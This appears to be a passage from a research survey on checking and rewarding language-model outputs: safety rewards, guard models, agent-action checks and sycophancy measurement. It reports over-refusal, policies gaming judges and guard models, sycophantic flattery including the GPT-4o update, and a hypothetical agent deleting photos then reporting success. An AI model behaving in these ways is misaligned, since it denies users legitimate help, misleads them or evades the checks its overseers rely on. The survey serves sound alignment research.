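Human review doesn't reliably catch security flaws either. While checking the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a vulnerability in code that an open-source project had accepted. People at the company confirmed it and reported it to the maintainers. An agent that tries to break a patch could usefully supplement a fixed list of rules, but the code may still be unsafe if the agent finds nothing.

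Formal verification can show that a stated property of the code holds for every input, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm the proof. For Dana's function, the property could be that the result times the number of short days equals the number of short days Dana worked. The faulty function violates this property, so no valid proof exists. The corrected function would still need a rule for months with no short days, to avoid dividing by zero.

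The choice of property matters as much as the choice of tests. If the developer asks only for a result between 0 and 1, the faulty function satisfies this for every input in which Dana worked at least one day and no date appears twice, so with those conditions assumed, a proof checker would accept it. Formal verification therefore suits code whose purpose is easy to state exactly, such as sorting or encryption, better than code that has to please a user.

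### Interfaces and the people who use them

A web page can run without errors and still have overlapping text or a button that does nothing. The Qwen team first had a language model judge web pages from their source code and screenshots, using a checklist with an average of 26 items. The judge ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages. The second result matters more for training, because a reward has to score individual pages. Policies trained with such judges also learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

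The team then built a judge that uses the page in a live browser:

1. A language model reads the task and information about the page, and writes a complete list of actions such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.
2. A program carries out the actions in the browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores images from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

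Writing the list of actions in advance takes less compute than choosing each action after seeing the previous result, but it prevents the system from investigating something unexpected. As a training reward, the browser judge led to better pages than the judges that saw only code and screenshots, and the code did not keep getting longer. In another experiment, the team sampled four pages per task and trained a model on those the browser judge selected. The model's score on the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The comparison was with the same model before this training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from the judge's choices.

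For everyday programming, the Qwen team used feedback from the people who had requested the work. A language model read 125,528 conversations between senior engineers and a coding assistant and labeled each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next request. Of the complaints, 56.6% concerned errors in the work and 21.1% concerned a misunderstood request, which tests based on the same misunderstanding would not catch. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. The feedback is less useful for hidden bugs, since an engineer who hasn't noticed a bug may also move on to the next request.

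## Checking for unsafe outputs and needless refusals

A program written to steal passwords can pass every test and satisfy the person who asked for it. Text can also do what was asked and still be unsafe, sometimes when nobody means any harm. In an example from *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user shows a model a picture of a bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks for help cleaning the bathroom according to instructions that call for both. Together they release toxic chlorine gas, yet models often worked out the quantities as if the request were routine. Such an answer can have correct arithmetic and follow the instructions exactly, so it would pass both of RewardAgent's checks.

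A safety check has to catch both harmful help like this and over-refusal, which is declining a request that was safe to answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that when they first trained a model at OpenAI on human safety ratings, it got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The training comparisons contained too few cases in which refusing a harmless request ranked low.

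### How the weights decide which answer wins

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars, and a checker scores three possible responses for safety and helpfulness. The reward is the helpfulness score plus the weighted safety score. The last column shows the product of the two scores instead.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum, safety weight 0.5 | Sum, safety weight 1 | Sum, safety weight 5 | Product |
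|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.20** | 1.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.05 | **1.50** | 5.10 | **0.54** |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.20 | **5.20** | 0.20 |

The instructions rank first when the safety weight is below 0.8, the overview when it is between 0.8 and 4, and the refusal when it is above 4. The scores are the same at every weight, so the developer would still have to choose the weight even if the checker were perfectly accurate. Extreme weights can also disrupt training. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that giving one part of a safety reward four times the weight of the others made training unstable and lowered the final scores.

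### Grading small statements

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to data. They divided OpenAI's requirements for a good response into short statements, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" or "answers at least part of the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response, and the total reward is

R(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

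Here r_RM is the ordinary preference score and φᵢ is usually one of these probabilities. Written rules determine how responses should rank. For a request that the model should decline, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental refusal lower, and an answer with forbidden content last. For a harmless request, a helpful answer ranks first. The researchers chose the weights to reproduce these rankings by minimizing, over pairs of responses,

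loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

Suppose the preference score is 2.5 for a response that gives forbidden instructions and 1.0 for a polite refusal. The only statement is "refuses", which has a probability of 0.05 for the first response and 0.95 for the second. With a weight of 2, the totals are 2.6 and 2.9. The refusal leads by only 0.3, which is 0.7 short of the required margin of 1, so the loss is 0.7. With a weight of 3, the totals are 2.65 and 3.85, and the loss is zero because the lead is more than 1. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the method needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts.

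They then compared three models in a human evaluation.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules greatly reduced needless refusals but also made the model slightly less safe. The test included only 70 requests to refuse and 283 to answer, and members of the research team did the evaluation. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Weaker graders led to more needless refusals but about the same level of safety. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had been using such rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

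### Guard models as rewards

A guard model is a safety classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that needs only one call per response. But a refusal is almost always safe, so a reward based only on the guard model's safe-or-unsafe label encourages refusing everything. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists over-refusal among the main ways models exploit a safety reward.

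*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a second label for whether the response complies. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. If the prompt only looks harmful, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0, so a refusal earns a third as much as a safe response that complies. This requires the developer to know in advance which prompts are harmful.

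Qwen3-8B was trained to look up written safety rules when it needed them. After it had imitated examples from a stronger model, 97.2% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe, but it refused 15.0% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward from guard models then cut needless refusals to 4.3% and raised safety to 99.0%. Guard models from the same family scored the tests, so the results may hide guard-model errors that the policy learned to exploit. The results are still much better than those of STAR-1, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning about explicit safety rules. With STAR-1, Qwen3-8B was safe on 91.2% of harmful prompts and refused 18.9% of harmless ones.

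Guard models can be overcautious themselves. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), heavy fine-tuning on labeled examples made a guard model flag more harmless requests as harmful.

### Rules that a solver can check

A guard model doesn't show why it classified a response as unsafe. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) separates the judgment into parts that people can inspect. A language model first assigns each prompt a topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for a specific method and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these labels into a verdict. For example, if the topic is sensitive and the user wants to know how to do something, a refusal is "justified" and a substantive answer is "harmful compliance". A fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which of two responses is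 preferred.

A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Anyone with the stored labels can recompute the preference without calling a model. However, no rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of labels.

The labels are less dependable than the rules. On prompts that six people had also labeled, the model was wrong in 43 of 182 cases about whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and every error was a false "yes". Such an error can make the rules treat a refusal as justified when the user should have received an answer. The model also returned no usable labels for eight of the 200 prompts, all eight of which were harmful requests about self-harm. When another model, GLM-4.5-Air, labeled the prompts instead, 46 of 465 preferences reversed and 10 disappeared.

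Training on these 465 preferences lowered a model's refusal rate on harmless but alarming prompts from 45.2% to 40.8%, and on toxic prompts from 86.1% to 85.0%. In a second comparison, on 443 of the same pairs, training on the rules' preferences led to a needless refusal rate 5.1 percentage points lower than training on the preferences of the same language model acting as an ordinary judge. The rule-based method had helped select the pairs, so this doesn't show that rules are better in general.

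One weakness is that the rules themselves count any substantive answer to a sensitive how-to question as harmful, even if it contains only safe alternatives. The overview of car theft could therefore rank below a refusal.

### What OpenAI's training methods reward

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to think about them before it answers. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a judge model scores the responses against those rules, and this score is the reward. The method can teach a model to apply complicated rules, but the reward depends on what the rules ask for, which for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models was mainly to choose correctly between complying and refusing.

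In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

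Their replacement, safe-completion training, uses

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the prompt and the final response, so the reward does not check the model's reasoning. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, a severe violation, which has a safety score of zero, gets zero reward however helpful it is. With a weighted sum, it could still score higher than a safe response. In the car theft example, the overview has a higher product than the step-by-step instructions, but a partial violation can still get the higher reward. If the overview's helpfulness were 0.4, its reward would be 0.36, below the 0.40 for the instructions.

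In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training: one learned to give safe completions and the other to refuse. Human reviewers compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's safety rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's mistakes also tended to be less severe. In automatic tests, however, it gave slightly more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests about illegal activity, which Yuan and colleagues think were mostly minor violations.

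A model can also respond with a clarifying question instead of refusing. If the user with the two cleaning products says only "follow the instructions on the labels", Cai and colleagues' model can respond with a question about whether the user plans to use both. Their reward prioritizes safety but also penalizes over-refusal. With their full method, the over-refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 38.4% to 19.7%.

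### Disagreement about what is unsafe

All these checks need a definition of "unsafe", but people and models disagree about it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of three reasons. Some annotators misapply the task, for example by marking a safe response as unsafe because the prompt was unsafe. Some rules are ambiguous about cases such as a response that declines to give an answer but explains how to search for it. People also have different values, so some object to any explicit information about sex while others consider it useful. Better training and clearer rules can reduce the first two kinds of disagreement, but a more accurate classifier can't resolve disagreements about values.

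Guard models reflect these differences. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent safety standards across datasets and guard models. Its own guard has a third label, "controversial", that developers can count as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues counted it as unsafe in their safety tests, though counting it as safe would have given higher scores. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers also prioritize different values.

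One response is to let each developer supply the definition. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes written safety rules as input along with the conversation. To teach it to follow the rules, they added and removed categories of forbidden content, and wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. The table shows F1 scores on two tests with unfamiliar safety rules (CoSApien and DynaBench) and two tests of over-refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench).

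| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable reward model (8B) | 0.946 | 0.758 | 0.941 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its base model | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.905 | 0.630 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.840 | 0.131 | 0.836 | 0.784 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.869 | 0.382 | 0.831 | 0.644 |
| OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.859 | 0.664 | 0.918 | 0.469 |

One model can therefore apply different safety rules, and apply them better than these guard models do. The over-refusal tests are somewhat artificial. They contain only prompts, so the researchers had each model judge an invented response made up of "Sure." and the prompt.

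The model doesn't fully follow the rules it is given. Under strict rules, it flagged 84.3% of responses that violated a particular category. Deleting that category from the rules lowered the rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while explicitly allowing the content lowered it by 70.8. A developer who wants to permit something should therefore allow it explicitly, because the model otherwise applies norms from its training.

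Jiang and colleagues also used the model as a reward to train Mistral-7B under five sets of rules, including one for a publisher in the Arab world and one for a film production company. Using this reward gave the best combined score for safety and helpfulness in all five cases. With online reinforcement learning, however, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety judge always produced a safer policy than using the configurable model. For the publisher, the policy trained with the configurable model scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, while the one trained with Llama scored 0.92 and 3.80. Which policy is better depends on how much the publisher values safety. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether a policy could exploit loopholes in the written rules.

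### Harm through actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear unnecessary files", and the agent deletes the only copies of some family photos, then reports that it has freed up space. A guard model that reads only the final message would miss this. To catch it, a check has to examine which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them and what they returned. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guard models built for different jobs, some for chat and others for records of agents' actions.

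Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, compared three kinds of reward for training agents that use tools:

- **Rules.** On a harmful task, the agent earns 1 for refusing without calling a tool. On a harmless task, it earns 1 for calling any tool, and on a sensitive task, for using only approved tools.
- **Guard model.** Qwen3Guard gives 1 for a safe result and −1 for an unsafe one.
- **Rubric.** GPT-5.1 writes yes-or-no criteria for each task, covering the choice of tools, the inputs to them, the final response and helpfulness. Programs check all the criteria except whether the response is a refusal, which a model judges. If p is the weighted share of criteria met in one area, the score for that area is 2p − 1, and the reward is based on a weighted average of the areas.

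The table shows average risk on four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, and a score for ordinary tool use, where higher is better.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B: risk / tool use | Qwen3-14B: risk / tool use | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk / tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Rules | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| Guard model | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0 |
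| Rubric | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, the rules and the guard model produced agents that repeated text or could not call tools. These agents had the lowest risk scores for that model because an agent that can't act does little harm. The rubric avoided these failures and did best on the other two models, although its lead on Qwen3-14B was small. GPT-5.1 wrote the rubric's criteria for each task, which gave it an advantage over the rules, which depended only on the type of task. None of the benchmark scores directly measures how often the agents refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

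Removing parts of the rubric showed that text and actions both need checking. The safety score was 84.1 with the full rubric, 72.1 without the criteria for the final response, and 78.4 without those for the choice of tools. Removing the criteria for tool inputs raised the safety score to 90.3 but made the agent worse at ordinary tasks.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, use pairwise comparisons instead of written criteria. A judge reads the complete records of four attempts at a task and compares every pair. Each attempt gets 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Training with this reward halved one model's score for harmful behavior, from 0.18 to 0.09. But the reward is only relative, so if all four attempts do harm, training still reinforces the least harmful one. Over-refusal is a risk for agents too. The researchers gave GPT-5 instructions for an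 optional safety check and a tool for refusing, without further training. It went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing over 90% of them, but it also began to refuse 24% of harmless ones.

Judges can also fall for tricks that mislead agents. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the better of two steps. GPT-4o was right 73.2% of the time on planning but only 39.2% on safety, where guessing would give 50%. On web pages with deceptive pop-ups, it was right 17.5% of the time. Newer models probably do better. A pop-up can't mislead a program that checks which tool an agent called, but the program catches only calls that someone thought to forbid.

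## Whether sycophancy can be checked

A safety check can start from written rules about what counts as harm. A rule against sycophancy is harder to write, because agreeing with the user is often right.

When a sycophantic model agrees with a false claim, a reference answer or a search can expose the error. There is often no reference answer when the model flatters the user or approves a bad decision. A check that penalizes all agreement would wrongly penalize the model for agreeing with a user who says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney. A check that looks only for false statements can miss sycophancy. For example, a user might be excited about putting all their retirement savings into a friend's restaurant and ask what the model thinks. The model should point out the risk, even though the user hopes for encouragement.

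### Reward models that side with the user

Fein and colleagues measured agreement with false claims in the same five reward models whose length bias they had studied. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the right answer the highest score. They then added the user's suggestion to the prompt and had the model score the answers again.

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Preferred the user's right answer |
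|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A reward model unaffected by the suggestion would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model shows the clearest sycophancy, since it preferred a right suggestion nearly always and a wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa also dropped the right answer in 40% of cases even when the user supported it, so any suggestion seems to disrupt its scoring.

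Projecting out a direction for agreement did not solve sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. For example, it could reduce agreement with a user who names a country's capital correctly.

Ordinary verifiers can already catch much sycophancy where an answer key exists. A fact checker can reject "Yes, it's Sydney" without knowing anything about the user, because the answer is false whoever believes it. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) reward a model for a correct final answer and for each reasoning step that makes it more certain of that answer. They train on cases where a user challenges a correct answer or asks a question that contains an error. They also warn that earlier remedies often overcorrected, leaving models that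 rejected correct statements from users and stubbornly defended their own mistakes.

### When optimizing a reward increases agreement

A reward model's preference for agreement does not always make the policy more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Under the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the share of agreeing responses rises if and only if

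average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses > average of exp(r/β) over correcting responses

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. When β is large, the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When β is small, a few responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 4. Agreeing then earns an average reward of 0.4, compared with 1 for correcting, so the reward model seems to favor honesty.

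| How the developer uses the reward | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 10 | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 50% |
| Best of 4 | 12% |
| Best of 16 | 39% |
| Best of 64 | 86% |

Only 3% of the responses are charming, so a sample of four rarely contains one, and the response selected from it is usually a correction. But a sample of 64 contains at least one charming response 86% of the time. A developer who tested the reward only with small samples would conclude that it reduces sycophancy.

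Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n made the answers more sycophantic as n grew, and on the others it made them less so.

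Shapira and colleagues trace the preference to the people who compare responses. In a Bradley-Terry model that fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. A majority for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward favors it on average. If raters chose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but chose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds would be about −0.09, and the reward would slightly favor correction. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it.

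They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief in the prompt. In the example with β = 1, a penalty of 0.85 would keep agreement at 30%. They prove that, of the corrections that prevent sycophancy from increasing, this one departs least from ordinary training, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty does not remove sycophancy already in the starting model.

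The penalty applies only to agreement with false beliefs, so it would not apply when a model agrees with the user who is right about Canberra. But somebody has to label the beliefs as true or false, and no answer key covers a claim like "this restaurant is a good investment." The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a policy under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

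### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a change to the reward made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers. The raters had written the prompts themselves, as in Shapira and colleagues'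 conjecture. However, OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the testing instructions did not mention sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the new version. Two days later it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

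A factuality check would probably not have prevented this, because a model can urge someone to act on impulse without making a false claim. The user trial could not reveal the problem either, because it measured whether people liked the responses. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch.

### Asking again without the user's opinion

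Paired prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion can reveal sycophancy without an answer key. For example, if a model praises a poem only when the user says they like it, a checker can detect the sycophancy without judging the poem's quality.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned this idea into a score for individual responses:

1. A grader rewrites the conversation without the signs of what the user wants to hear. It keeps every fact that the task depends on, and it must not replace the opinion with its opposite.
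2. The model under test answers the rewritten prompt with no memory of the first conversation.
3. The grader compares the substance of the two answers, such as the rating, the recommendation and the concerns they raise. It ignores differences in warmth, wording and length.
4. It records whether the original answer moved toward the user's wishes, away from them or neither, and how far, on a scale from 0 to 4.

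Their first version had no second answer and looked for signs such as praise. They replaced it because praise can be deserved.

In the restaurant case, the rewritten prompt would describe the investment without the user's excitement. If the model warns against the investment there but approves it for the excited user, the check detects sycophancy. The check finds nothing if the model approves the plan both times. The same limit applies to the shop owner's accusation against Dana. If the model still calls eight days out of ten strong evidence when nothing in the prompt suggests that anyone wants that answer, it has made a reasoning error, and detecting that requires a different verifier.

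A user who is right causes a problem for the check only when the model would get the answer wrong without the user's view. Suppose the model answers "Sydney" to the neutral question and "Canberra" after the user names Canberra. The answer has improved, but the check would count it as sycophantic because it moved toward the user's view. Fein and colleagues avoided this by using only questions that the reward model could already answer. Another solution is to label the user's claims in advance. SycoDrift, the test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each claim for its validity, the stakes and how open the question is, so that the grader can distinguish proper agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting. These labels bring back part of the answer key that paired prompts were supposed to avoid.

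### A penalty that someone can read

Gaebler and colleagues used these scores in a reward built from a rubric. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria. They used the 89 most important criteria in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's scores on these criteria.

To set the weights, they gave the full constitution to the model they planned to train, had it rank candidate responses, and fitted weights that reproduced the rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy came out positive for Gemma 3 12B, so the fitted reward favored it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A judge may therefore favor sycophancy even when told not to. Anyone could see this preference in the list of weights, whereas in an ordinary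 reward model it would be hidden among billions of parameters.

The researchers tried two corrections. One subtracts an explicit penalty:

new reward = fitted reward − λ · (sycophancy + performative independence)

Performative independence means moving away from the user's wishes for no good reason. Suppose a model rates a solution 5 out of 5 without being given the user's opinion. Lowering the rating to 3 is sycophancy if the user dislikes the solution and performative independence if the user likes it. Penalizing both prevents the policy from earning reward by contradicting people, the overcorrection that Beigi and colleagues warned about.

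The other correction refits the weights so that desirable behaviors can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine how much each criterion matters, but they can no longer make the reward favor an undesirable behavior. The weight on sycophancy can still be zero, in which case the reward ignores it, so a developer who wants to discourage sycophancy may also need the explicit penalty.

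To test the penalty, the researchers asked models to rate poems and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked the work. They then trained the models to imitate the candidate response with the highest reward for each prompt. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between ratings of liked and disliked work for all three models, including on written arguments, which were not in the training data. With the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in any existing model they compared. Starting from the sign-constrained weights gave similar results.

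Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader makes mistakes, and a sycophantic response can win if it wrongly gets a low sycophancy score. The method has also been tested only under mild optimization, since the policy imitated responses from a fixed set and never searched for new ones that might exploit the grader. The experiment covered opinions about finished work but not requests to approve a plan.

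### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from survey research, instead of an answer key or a judge. The Bayesian Truth Serum is a form of peer prediction, which scores each person's answer against other people's answers.

In their version, the policy answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, under pressure from a user with an opinion. Each response also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward is

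ln(actual share of this answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ this response's prediction)

The first term rewards an answer that is more common in the group than its members predicted, with their predictions combined by geometric mean. The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions.

This can favor honesty because respondents treat their own view as evidence of what others think. People who hold a view give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. Each respondent should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their own honest answer is. A response that merely repeats the user's opinion has no such advantage if the predictions already account for some responses doing that.

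Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. In a group of ten responses, seven answer "false" and three agree with the user by answering "true". If every response predicted that 60% would answer "false", that answer is more common than predicted and earns 0.13, while "true" earns −0.31. If every response predicted 80% instead, "true" is more common than predicted and earns 0.38, while "false" earns −0.16. The answers are the same in both cases, so the reward discourages sycophancy only when the predictions are reasonably accurate.

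Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The responses behave like independent respondents who share the same prior beliefs and try to maximize their scores.
- Each response's honest view carries information about the views of the others.
- A sycophantic response repeats the user's opinion whatever its own view, and this happens at random with a fixed probability.

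The result concerns average rewards and does not prove that training will reduce sycophancy. The reward also does not distinguish a group that always reports its belief from one that always reports the opposite. A unanimous group with fully confident predictions earns zero, so the reward provides no training signal to correct it, even if every member has adopted the user's view.

For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. On three of four other small models, though, the share of changed answers stayed about the same or rose slightly. On the fourth it fell, but only after the researchers used the answer key to avoid a later version that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. This test used single questions, with only 100 items and one training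 run per model. In a separate test with repeated objections, all five models held their positions longer.

The explanation is also uncertain, because rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full reward, even though the prediction term does not depend on which answer a response gives. Training on examples with correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% and used about one eightieth of the computation. Peer prediction is therefore mainly of interest where labels are scarce.

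The reward works well for a user who is right if the model already shares their view. If the model wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital, the reward reinforces that belief, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge. Advice about the restaurant would first have to become a question with fixed answers, such as "Is this a sensible investment?" Even then, the reward would favor the model's own opinion of the plan, good or bad. The experiments did not include open-ended advice, where people most often need an honest opinion.

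### Whether judges recognize flattery and bad advice

The second form of sycophancy, which researchers call social sycophancy, is excessive protection of how users want to see themselves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a study of relationship advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

ELEPHANT, a benchmark for this behavior, relies largely on an LLM judge. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), GPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions about a response: whether it emotionally validates the user, avoids direct guidance, and accepts the user's premise. *SyPS* (2026) uses a GPT-4-based judge to give one label for whether a response endorses the user's framing or offers a more independent assessment. In its set of statements that contain assumptions, any agreement counts as sycophantic,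 so agreeing with a sound assumption would count against the model.

A judge that looks for validation can misclassify kindness as deference. "I can see why this excites you, but don't put your retirement savings into it" validates a feeling and rejects the plan. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) tested this by rewriting human replies to be more receptive, meaning more open to the other person's view. The conclusions stayed the same, but sycophancy evaluations classed the rewritten replies as more sycophantic. A reward based on such a judge could teach a model to be cold without making its advice more honest. The paper also reports a simple way to make responses much more receptive without making them defer more to the user.

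For moral questions, ELEPHANT uses two substitutes for an answer key, both based on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. The first is the verdict of the forum's users. The second is a version of the post told from the opposite side. A model that finds the narrator not at fault in both versions is probably siding with whoever is talking, although in some conflicts neither person did anything wrong. The second check needs no verdict from anyone, but it can't be used for the plan to invest in a restaurant, because that plan involves no conflict with another person.

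For plans like that, human judgment of particular responses is the closest thing to an answer key. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, collected 420 prompts, each with a principled response and a sycophantic one, and had people mark the better reasoned of the two. In one example, a manager asks whether a colleague's divorce is a reason to give her a good review even though she missed deadlines and did poor work. The sycophantic response praises the manager's empathy and recommends a positive review. The principled one recommends honest feedback and separate support.

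The researchers then used language models as judges on 75 of the pairs, half of them chosen because the responses were close in quality. Mixtral 8×7B agreed with the human choice 96.0% of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.7%. Three other models scored between 0% and 16%, mainly because they did not answer in the required format. Four of GPT-4o's five errors concerned relationships and ethics. The results are encouraging for models that are now old, but choosing between a principled and a sycophantic response is easier than judging one response alone. In best-of-n sampling, every candidate might approve of the plan, which would leave the judge no principled response to choose.

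Warning the judges about their weaknesses mostly lowered their accuracy. Pandey and colleagues wrote each model an instruction to avoid its most common type of error, such as considering only the logic and ignoring the user's feelings. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 61.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 88.0% to 78.7%. Among the models that had followed the format, only Mixtral improved, and it judged just one more pair correctly.

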